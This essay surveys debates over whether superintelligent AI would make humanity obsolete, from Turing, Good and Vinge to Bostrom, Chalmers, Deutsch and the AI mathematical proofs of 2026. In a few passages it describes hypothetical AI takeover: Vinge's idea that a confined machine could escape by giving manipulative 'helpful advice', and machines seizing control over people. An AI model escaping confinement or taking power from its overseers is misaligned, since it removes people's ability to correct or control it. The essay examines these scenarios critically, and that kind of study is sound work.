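# Whether advanced AI would make humanity obsolete, and how experts react to the prospect

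## What does it mean to say that AI would make humanity obsolete?

Human obsolescence, in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), is the prediction that machines will do what people do so much better that people will no longer be useful, influential or important. It could come true without anyone dying. Mathematicians, roboticists, novelists and philosophers have predicted versions of it since the early years of electronic computing, some with dread and some with enthusiasm.

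The argument that AI would make humanity obsolete usually has several steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, collected seven chains of reasoning from six speakers and condensed them into one sequence. In that sequence, AI systems first match or exceed human thinking across broad domains. People then contribute nothing unique or necessary and become a "biological bottleneck". Next, the systems copy themselves and operate independently, or count as the next stage of development. Finally, they take over the dominant role on Earth and leave people at the margins. Each step is a different claim about people, and accepting the first does not commit someone to the rest, because a machine could outperform people at everything and still be under its owner's control.

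### Superintelligence

The machine in this argument is normally a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of the term in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describing an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. A program that excels only at chess would not qualify.

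Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community. They manage things that no single person could, but Bostrom denied that they are intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition leaves open what the system is made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it has any experiences. It requires the system to beat the best individual brain in each field, which is a lower bar than beating everything that humanity achieves by working together.

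### Four meanings of "obsolete"

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, defines obsolescence as the state of no longer being useful or used, and argues that it is always relative to some goal or standard. A thirty-year-old computer may run its word processor as well as it ever did, but it is obsolete because the software, networks and other machines around it have changed. A person similarly becomes obsolete when their capacities no longer meet the standards of their society. This can happen because the person declines, the standards shift, or a rival improves. The "human computers" who once did arithmetic by hand for scientific and military research became obsolete without losing any skill, because electronic machines raised the standard beyond what they could reach.

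If obsolescence is relative, then "humanity will be obsolete" is an unfinished sentence, and writers on AI finish it in at least four ways.

People are *surpassed* when machines do the same things better, as pocket calculators do with arithmetic. People are *unneeded* when human work is no longer worth paying for, or adds nothing to the result. This has gone far in one trade, farming. Danaher (2019) reports in *Automation and Utopia* that about 40% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and 2% in 2000, while farms produced more than before. People are *powerless* when they no longer influence what happens to them or to the world, like the inhabitants of a conquered city whose new rulers feed them well but never consult them. And people are *unimportant* when human lives and achievements count for little beside those of machines. A composer who finishes a good symphony in a year when machines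 produce ten thousand better ones may feel unimportant, rightly or wrongly. Whether people are unimportant is a value judgement, so employment figures and test scores could not settle it.

These conditions often occur separately. Chess programs have long surpassed every human player, yet people still enter tournaments, work hard to improve and enjoy it, as Danaher points out. Pensioners are no longer needed at work but still vote. A Catholic priest in a country where people have stopped going to church may be unneeded even though no rival has surpassed him. Enslaved farm workers had almost no power, even though landowners depended heavily on them.

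Even careful writers confuse the senses of "obsolete". In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher announces that "human obsolescence is imminent" and considers the objection that people have never mattered more. There were about 7.6 billion people when he wrote, and by one estimate humans, their livestock and their pets had grown from under 0.1% of the mass of land vertebrates 10,000 years ago to 98% by the late twentieth century. He replies that the technology behind this dominance is now taking over the decisions too. But he then explains "no longer useful" as no longer controlling the fate of the planet, although people could lose either their usefulness or their control without losing the other.

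Danaher distinguishes narrow obsolescence, in one skill or trade, from general obsolescence across nearly everything a person might do, and he doubts that the general kind makes sense for humanity. He argues that people do not serve a fixed list of purposes that machines could exhaust. They also value some activities, such as games and friendships, for their own sake, so a more efficient substitute would not provide what they value. He acknowledges, however, that societies built around paid work may fail to offer alternatives in time, which would leave some people obsolete in practice. People can also be seen as obsolete when they are not, as when families and employers assume that the elderly have nothing to contribute. The argument is persuasive about whether people would remain useful, but much less reassuring about whether they would keep power, since inventing a new game does not give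 anyone a say in how the world is run.

None of the four senses means extinction. Danaher notes that one must still exist to count as obsolete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the distinction more formally, treating effective human agency as a quantity between 0 (no meaningful influence over large decisions) and 1 (strong influence). A surviving humanity is permanently disempowered if people lose that influence and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it, even if they are numerous and prosperous. Handing a task to a machine does not meet this definition. A city that lets software run its traffic lights keeps its power as long as the council can change the settings or remove the software.

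### How the idea developed

The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the prospect in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May 1951. He began with what he called universality, the ability of a digital computer with the right program to imitate any other calculating machine. If a brain is a machine of this kind, a big enough computer can imitate it. Turing conceded that critics could reasonably challenge the assumptions and that nobody knew how to write the program. He guessed that the computer would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, where he worked.

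Turing then asked where success would leave people, since a machine that could think might think more intelligently than they do. Even if people kept control of it, perhaps by cutting its power at crucial moments, he thought humanity would "feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in theory, he observed, but people have lived beside these animals for so long, without the animals growing much cleverer, that they assume it is millions of years off. If machines were to supersede humanity at all, he thought, it would almost certainly happen within the next millennium. Speakers on the subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort" by saying that no machine could ever imitate some human characteristic, but Turing said he had no such comfort to offer.

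In another talk from about the same time, Turing went further and expected the machines eventually to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). But he thought intellectuals would still have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying, so people in his future would be powerless but busy, roughly the reverse of a pensioner's situation.

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design an even better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge (1993) quoted this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued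 its most disturbing consequences.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, wrote an essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. It predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, the point beyond which existing models of the world stop working. He expected an ever smaller elite to do the productive work as it approached. He argued that governments could not stop the process, because each advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. He also thought that confining the machine would not work, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers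 would have what felt to it like years to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

Vinge thought humans might go extinct, and that this might not be the worst outcome. He also imagined a grim future in which minds of roughly human ability are needed as components of larger minds but control nothing. Some of them would only process signals.

Vinge's forecast has weaker support than its confident opening suggests. He extrapolated from decades of steady improvement in computer hardware, and he admitted that he had "only analogies" for what would follow, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of his time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress could level off, bringing a golden age but no Singularity. He recommended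 a different approach, "intelligence amplification", that would combine people and computers so closely that the superhuman mind would be partly human. It is unclear whether humanity would become obsolete in that case.

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", which drew a large crowd. Two 1999 books had prompted it, one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and both men spoke. According to the announcement, which the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) passed on in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, their thesis was that researchers in computing and related fields were "striving, perhaps unwittingly, to render themselves obsolete". By 2023 Hofstadter feared that AI would become as incomprehensible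 to people as people are to cockroaches.

An attendee's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, put the audience at 700 to 800. According to the report, Hofstadter said openly that he had stacked the panel with people already inclined to take something like machine sentience seriously, because he did not want another debate about whether machines could be conscious. The day is therefore poor evidence of what experts in general believed in 2000. Even so, Kurzweil quarrelled with Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who warned against technologies that reproduce and modify themselves. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all development work, but about half an hour later Kurzweil granted that racing ahead with everything was probably naive.

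Another panellist, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, rejected the premise. In an essay on his website, The Technium, with the same title as the symposium, he argued that replacement is rare in nature. New species mostly fit in among the old ones, and most extinctions come from causes such as climate change and comets, so the "replacement or obsoleteness of the human species seems unlikely". This is a decent argument against extinction by competition, but it doesn't rule out the other possibilities, because a species can keep its niche and have no influence over anything outside it. His stronger point was that calculators were already better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, yet nobody felt threatened because their kind of intelligence is so different. If he is right, being surpassed need not make people feel unimportant.

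By 2025 the worry had moved from symposia into a public campaign. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its preamble lists concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to potential extinction, and so treats obsolescence, disempowerment and extinction as separate dangers. The institute's newsletter reported that almost 65,000 people signed within the month, including eight Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The formal demand does not include the list of concerns, so a signature shows support for a ban but not which of the dangers the signatory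 had in mind.

### What had already happened by December 2026

Part of the prediction has already come true, since machines have surpassed people at arithmetic, chess and a growing range of other intellectual work. Bostrom defined superintelligence as a system that beats the best human in practically every field, and no publicly known system does that. The claim that people will become unneeded is still a forecast. A 2026 statement on the threat of large-scale job losses, described by the law firm CMS, implies that governments and companies could still steer AI towards complementing workers. One signatory, the economist Anton Korinek, warned that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt but AI may allow "only a few years". The loss of human power also remains a prediction, because people still own the machines and write the laws that apply to them.

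## How far above human intelligence could a machine be?

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires a machine to be much smarter than the best human brains, but leaves open how much smarter. People might still be able to read such a machine's work, find mistakes in it and argue about it. Predictions that people will be powerless or unimportant beside machines usually assume a far wider gap, sometimes so wide that people could not follow what the machines were doing. Writers who expect such a gap argue that machines would keep improving after overtaking people, and describe several kinds of superiority this could bring.

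### The intelligence explosion

In *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), I. J. Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, they could probably build the equivalent of a baby, and for slightly more, a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected this to lead to "an explosive development in science". In his famous paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he called the result of machines designing better machines an intelligence explosion, and wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

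Good's argument gives a direction but no distance. Each machine might design a better one, but the improvements might be tiny, or might soon stop. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that critics could see which step they needed to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

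- *Equivalence:* people will build AI within centuries.
- *Extension:* AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
- *Amplification:* AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades.

Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue.

He supported equivalence by arguing that the brain is a physical machine, which engineers should eventually be able to imitate, and that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence. Extension depends on whether the method used to create a human-level mind can be improved. Programs and learning algorithms nearly always can be, but nobody knows how to improve human reproduction so that it produces geniuses.

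The amplification premise determines the size of the gap. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: a more intelligent designer is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

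Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But he argued that small differences in human design ability seem to have large effects, since Turing helped produce the computer and an average person would have produced nothing comparable. He added that faster hardware could compensate for diminishing returns. If a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to double its speed, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and an infinite number of them would fit into four years. Physics would stop the process long before infinity, but Chalmers saw little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached them.

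In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. The dispute is hard to settle because "100 times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Chalmers admits that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. His reconstruction makes a very large gap a serious possibility, but the size of the gap cannot be calculated from it.

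### Speed, numbers and quality

A machine could surpass human intelligence in more than one way. In the chapter "Forms of Superintelligence" of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A year contains about 8,766 hours, so at 1,000 times human speed a year of thought takes just under nine hours. Higher speeds, including the two that Bostrom used as examples, give more extreme results:

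| Speed compared with a person | Time for a year of thought | Time for a forty-year career | How long a one-hour experiment would seem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 8.8 hours | 15 days | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 times | 53 minutes | 35 hours | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 21 minutes | 114 years |

Bostrom based his confidence in such speeds on hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor in 2014 ran two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical signals travel at the speed of light. However, these figures compare components, and one chip cycle is not equivalent to one neuron firing, so a mind built from chips would not necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person.

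A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. Bostrom imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one Newton or Einstein is born for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. But adding minds is usually less effective than adding speed. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together would be only a little quicker. Phil Goetz, a member of the group, reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He had not posted the data, and other members disagreed about whether the cause was poor organisation or a shortage of easy discoveries. Either way, a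 million times as many scientists would not make a million times as many discoveries. Copies of one program might do better than people, because they could share goals and exchange memories directly.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This idea is the vaguest because nobody has met a mind above the human range. Bostrom illustrated it with animals and unusual gaps in human ability. People with congenital amusia, for example, cannot recognise a simple tune, although their minds work normally in most other respects. He inferred that some talents depend on specialised brain circuits as well as general brainpower, and that there may be useful talents for which no human has the circuits.

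Only this kind of superiority, in which a machine has ideas that a human brain cannot hold, would make machines incomprehensible to us however long we tried. A fast machine takes the same steps as a person, so a person with enough time could take them too. In a collective of human-level minds, a human could have done any piece of the work. Nobody would have time to read everything that either system produced, but a reader could understand any part of it with effort.

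Bostrom made a slightly weaker claim, suggesting that some problems would be out of reach for the other kinds of system "for all practical purposes". These problems would have many interdependent parts, and nobody could check a partial solution separately. He thought some problems in strategy, art and science might qualify, but conceded that people cannot clearly see which ones.

### Can people understand anything that can be understood?

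The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues for universality, the thesis that human minds can in principle understand anything that can be understood, given time and tools. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that a brain can run any program a computer can, so its hardware limits it only in speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Even if a machine had a special organ of mathematical insight, he said, that organ could only be a device that turns some signals into others, and surgeons could in principle connect an artificial one to a human brain.

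The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. He wrote that if extra computation could not remedy this inability to understand, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

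This is the weakest step in his argument. Some minds could be able to explain everything in the world and others only part of it, without anything supernatural being involved. Ruling this out requires assuming that all minds capable of explanation have the same range, which is the point in dispute. People could not easily test that assumption themselves, since anyone who lacked a concept would not know what was missing.

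Several contributors to the discussion objected that computing something is different from understanding it. One gave the example of a kindergarten child who learns to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic. The child could carry out every operation without knowing why anyone would want to, or how it related to anything else. The same contributor accepted that people with enough added hardware could come to understand anything, but thought they might be unable to explain it to the people they used to be. Deutsch's remedy would therefore work by replacing ordinary human minds with better ones, and would do little for people who kept their original minds.

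The more damaging reply concerns time. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, accuses Deutsch of confusing theoretical range with actual performance. Every general-purpose computer can run the same programs if it has unlimited memory and time, but nobody would swap a new laptop for a machine from 1980. Deutsch concedes that some problems would take a brain longer than the age of the universe, but a human lifetime is a much tighter limit. A machine running at 1,000 times human speed would do forty years of thinking in about fifteen days. Someone who had to retrace every step would need a whole career to do so, and by then the machine would have thought for another 40,000 years. The universality thesis could therefore be true and people would still never understand most of what the machine knew.

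Learners seldom have to retrace every step of a discovery. Students learn in a year the calculus that took mathematicians centuries to develop, because teachers leave out the dead ends. Whether people can understand machine discoveries therefore depends largely on whether those discoveries can be compressed into short enough explanations. The universality thesis does not guarantee that they can.

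### Is intelligence a single ladder?

Kevin Kelly, who doubted at the Stanford symposium that machines would replace people, also doubts that machine intelligence could be "above" human intelligence. In a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel, he called "smarter than humans" meaningless because intelligence consists of many separate abilities. Squirrels, for example, remember the exact locations of thousands of acorns for years, which no person can do. He argued that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a machine that tried to do everything would do nothing very well. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical feat, although machines as a class do. Kelly expected a great variety of unfamiliar minds that would be "extra-human" but not superhuman.

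Someone who accepts most of this can still expect a large gap. A machine that beats people at every ability on Kelly's list is superior even if the abilities are never combined into one score. Bostrom's definition likewise compares machines with people field by field. Chalmers offered a version of the intelligence explosion that needs no general measure of intelligence. It requires one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second that tends to increase with it, such as scientific reasoning. He granted that the link is an open question for each ability, and he found it more plausible for doing science than for being happy. A machine could therefore be far ahead of people in some fields and barely ahead, or behind, in others.

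Kelly's trade-offs apply mainly when a designer has fixed resources. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a machine can fill a warehouse and contain a specialist for every task. His prediction about general-purpose systems also looks wrong now. Claude, which people use for tasks as different as writing letters and building software, was the model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

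One of Kelly's arguments weakens Deutsch's position more than Bostrom's. Kelly noted that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, and that "real time makes a huge difference". He meant this as a warning to people who hope to reproduce human minds in silicon, but it applies equally to people who hope to keep up with machines by thinking for longer.

### Limits that apply to every mind

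Greater intelligence would not remove every obstacle. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing papers. Someone has to run experiments, which take time because cells age at their own pace. To a machine thinking a million times as fast as a person, an hour in the laboratory would seem to last more than a century.

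Chaos sets another limit. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow exponentially, so each extra day of forecast requires still more precise measurements. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would allow only about ten more doublings, or twenty extra days of warning. Nobody could forecast a particular storm years ahead through greater intelligence alone.

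More computing power also helps little with some problems. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination, and each extra piece doubles the number of combinations, a machine a million times as fast can handle only about twenty more pieces in the same time. In October 2026 an AI showed that many practical problems are hard in a related sense by proving the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for a whole family of optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than a standard method gives is therefore "NP-hard". Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, however clever the person or machine looking for one.

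These limits reduce what a superintelligence could achieve, but they do not show that people are close to them. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments and can run many at once. An approximate answer is often good enough, and the hardest cases of a problem may never come up in practice. Experts also misjudge where the barriers are. The same October release included a new way to calculate Fourier transforms, which break signals into their component frequencies. It beat a speed barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The gap between people and machines is likely to be widest where results depend mainly on thinking, as in mathematics and software, and narrower where they depend on slow experiments or chaotic events.

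### What the mathematics of 2026 showed

Mathematics is a good place to look for a large gap between machine and human intelligence, because it requires no laboratory and a computer can check many of the answers. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. People understood some of the solutions quickly, but others were far too long or obscure for anyone to read when they appeared.

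In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows barely faster than *n*. According to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the model produced an argument of several pages, which experts checked and found correct. The argument constructs arrangements with about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is roughly 10^−38. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Sawin and others then refuted another of Erdős's conjectures, about sums and products, doing almost all of the work themselves but taking direct inspiration from the machine's proof. Mathematicians clearly understood the proof, since they improved it and used it elsewhere. They had probably missed it because most were trying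 to prove Erdős right and few specialists in his kind of geometry know the algebraic number theory it requires.

An answer can be very hard to discover but easy to understand, as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It stated that if such a formula passes a certain test with derivatives, another formula of the same type reverses it. By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample with three variables. Checking it means calculating the derivatives and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the counterexample that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He wrote that it was extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been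 very unlikely to find it.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, limits the advantage of quantum computers on random data. In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had proved the conjecture using an internal version of Claude. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that within days, experts had gone over and understood the proof, and four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an exposition. He had not yet understood the proof himself, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

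OpenAI's 372 results were much harder to understand. The day after their release on 6 October, Aaronson thought that almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper on it impossible to read without help from AI. The paper introduced a recursive code that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". But many of Moshkovitz's complaints were about bad writing, including irrelevant citations, unexplained steps, and claims scattered across the paper. When asked, OpenAI's model Astra combined the scattered claims into a sensible statement. Moshkovitz also suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Seven weeks later, Frank Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, still described OpenAI's proofs as incomprehensible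 and impractically long.

Landymore wrote mainly about an even more extreme case, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as random chance would allow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with no paper explaining the argument. Lean's developers said the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. So people knew the hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. Aaronson predicted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians would probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

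Most of the proof's length turned out to be avoidable. Alpöge admitted that his original estimate of 250,000 pages had been a joke, that the true figure was about 60,000, and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. Outsiders began to navigate the proof, and one published *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of its 175,187 files. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that volunteers using automatic tools could remove only about 8% of the code. Then the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau, some colleagues and Claude rewrote the whole proof in a few days. Their compact version has about 76,000 lines. A longer version, with about 300,000 lines of code, includes explanations and guides for human readers.

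Someone who read for eight hours every day, spending ten seconds on each line, would need sixteen and a half years to read the original and less than four weeks to read the compact version. Jay used Alpöge's joke figure to estimate that the compact version corresponds to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. With 60,000 pages instead, the same calculation gives about 310, although the conversion is rough because compressed code fits more mathematics into each line. Understanding the lines is also harder than reading them, and at the end of November, when the readable edition was only days old, mathematicians were still struggling to make sense of the argument.

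The Riemann proof was unreadable at first mainly because of its length and presentation, difficulties of the kind that Deutsch says time and tools can overcome. But the most effective tool was the AI itself. The volunteers' automatic methods barely shortened the proof, and Moshkovitz needed Astra to make sense of the Unique Games paper. People may increasingly have to rely on machines to explain what machines have found. If new results keep arriving faster than experts can study them, people could also fall permanently behind, even if they are capable of understanding every idea.

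These results cannot show whether some ideas are beyond human minds. Lean breaks a proof into small steps that can each be checked, whereas Bostrom expected problems inaccessible to humans to lack such steps. People could also understand what the answers meant, and they had posed all of the questions, so the list could not have included a problem that no human could formulate.

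## What do the comparisons with ants, dogs and gorillas show?

Nobody has lived beside a mind far more intelligent than a human one, so writers who try to imagine it usually compare people with animals. Vinge relied on such analogies, and most later writers have had little else to rely on. These writers take a relation between people and some animal, attribute it to the difference in intelligence, and infer that machines would stand in the same relation to people. The inference fails if something other than intelligence explains how people treat the animal, or if people differ from the animal in a way that matters. The choice of animal also matters, because humans have power over pet dogs, gorillas in reserves and ants under building sites, but these animals fare very differently.

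### Horses, dogs and pets

The English writer Samuel Butler made one of the earliest comparisons while farming sheep in New Zealand. His letter *Darwin among the Machines*, dated 13 June 1863 and addressed to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, described machines as a new form of life and predicted that people would one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler argued that humanity would probably be better off as a domestic animal than in its wild state, since people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly. He thought machines would also have a reason to be kind, because they would need people to produce, feed and repair them.

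That last reason is the weak point, because a superintelligence with robots might mine, build and repair everything it needed, unlike a steam engine, which needs people to shovel its coal. Horses also soon lost most of their work to engines. Being needed doesn't guarantee kind treatment either, since people need sheep but still kill them for food.

In his novel *Erewhon*, Butler described the opposite dependence, that of humans on machines. A fictional author warns that machines have allowed the population to grow so large that people could not give them up without "much present suffering". He adds that many seem ready to let machines overtake them instead, and to accept "so dishonourable a future", because they expect to be comfortable. Together, the two texts suggest that the side that can more easily manage without the other has the power.

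The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, was also thinking of dependence when he said of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach (1970), in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported his fear that computers running an economy or a nuclear defence system might put efficiency before ethics. Minsky said nobody could just unplug them, because switching off a system that runs a country's entire economy "is like cutting off its food supply". Once computers had control, he warned, people might never get it back.

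The article is an imperfect source. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and in it Minsky predicts a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky also liked to shock people. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls that one of Minsky's former associates told him not to use an outrageous remark unless Minsky said it three times. But the argument does not depend on the forecast or on how seriously Minsky meant the joke, since people would be relying on luck if they could survive only because machines happened to like them.

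Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, seems to have found the prospect less alarming. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* quotes him as imagining people as the dogs of robots and adding that he is rooting for the machines. The quotation combines two separate answers from Liversidge's interview for *Omni* magazine, *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987). Shannon said he was rooting for machines when Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him. Several questions later, he said he could easily imagine being friends with a robot, and that in future "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". He also said he did not know whether machines would replace people. The interview shows that Shannon liked machines and expected them to become better than us, but it does not show that he wanted people to become like dogs to them.

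The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that it would be bad to be a pet even with a kind owner. He uses Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to consider the weaker party's interests or opinions. A dog that has the run of the house is still dominated in this sense, because its owner can shut the door at any time.

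Sparrow considers the objection that a friendly machine would interfere only for people's good. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. People are free under a government because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence could presumably stop them from doing either. Even if its designers guaranteed that it would never want to harm anyone, it would still have the power to, and Sparrow counts that power as domination.

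This last step is less convincing. If a machine will certainly never use its power over people, they have much less to fear from it than a dog has from an owner who may change his mind. Anyone who thinks freedom requires only the absence of actual interference, which philosophers call negative liberty, will also reject Sparrow's conclusion. But both sides can agree that even a comfortable dog has no say in how its owner runs the household.

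### Ants in the way

The physicist Stephen Hawking made a much less comfortable comparison, between humans and ants. UPI (2015) reported on 8 October that he had answered questions on Reddit, including one from a teacher who asked what to tell students about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* gives his full answer. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably does not hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes the same passage from his last book. The physicist Max Tegmark used an almost identical example in Scientific American's interview *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

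Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, made a similar comparison in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, dated 15 October in Ezra's Bookshelf's *How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?* (2025). The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes him on builders who put a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be: "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper." Hawking warned that people would be in trouble if the machine's goals did not match theirs, and he urged his readers to prevent that mismatch. Yudkowsky expects it to happen and thinks it would kill everyone.

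Newport objects that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone would build such a machine. He compares Yudkowsky to a scientist who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without showing that one can be cloned. This objection applies to the forecast but not to the analogy, which concerns what would happen if the machine existed.

The engineer who floods an anthill because he does not care about ants does serious harm without hatred, which is enough to refute the belief that a machine would have to hate people to harm them. But the example does not show that a superintelligence would care as little about people as the engineer does about ants, and critics of Hawking and Yudkowsky would dispute that claim.

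The flood kills only the ants in one valley, whereas human extinction would require the machine's projects to spread until people had nowhere to live. Human projects have spread across most of the planet, and ants have survived them in enormous numbers, but many larger animals have died out. Hunters wiped out the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, within a few centuries of people's arrival. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, disappeared within about thirty years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741.

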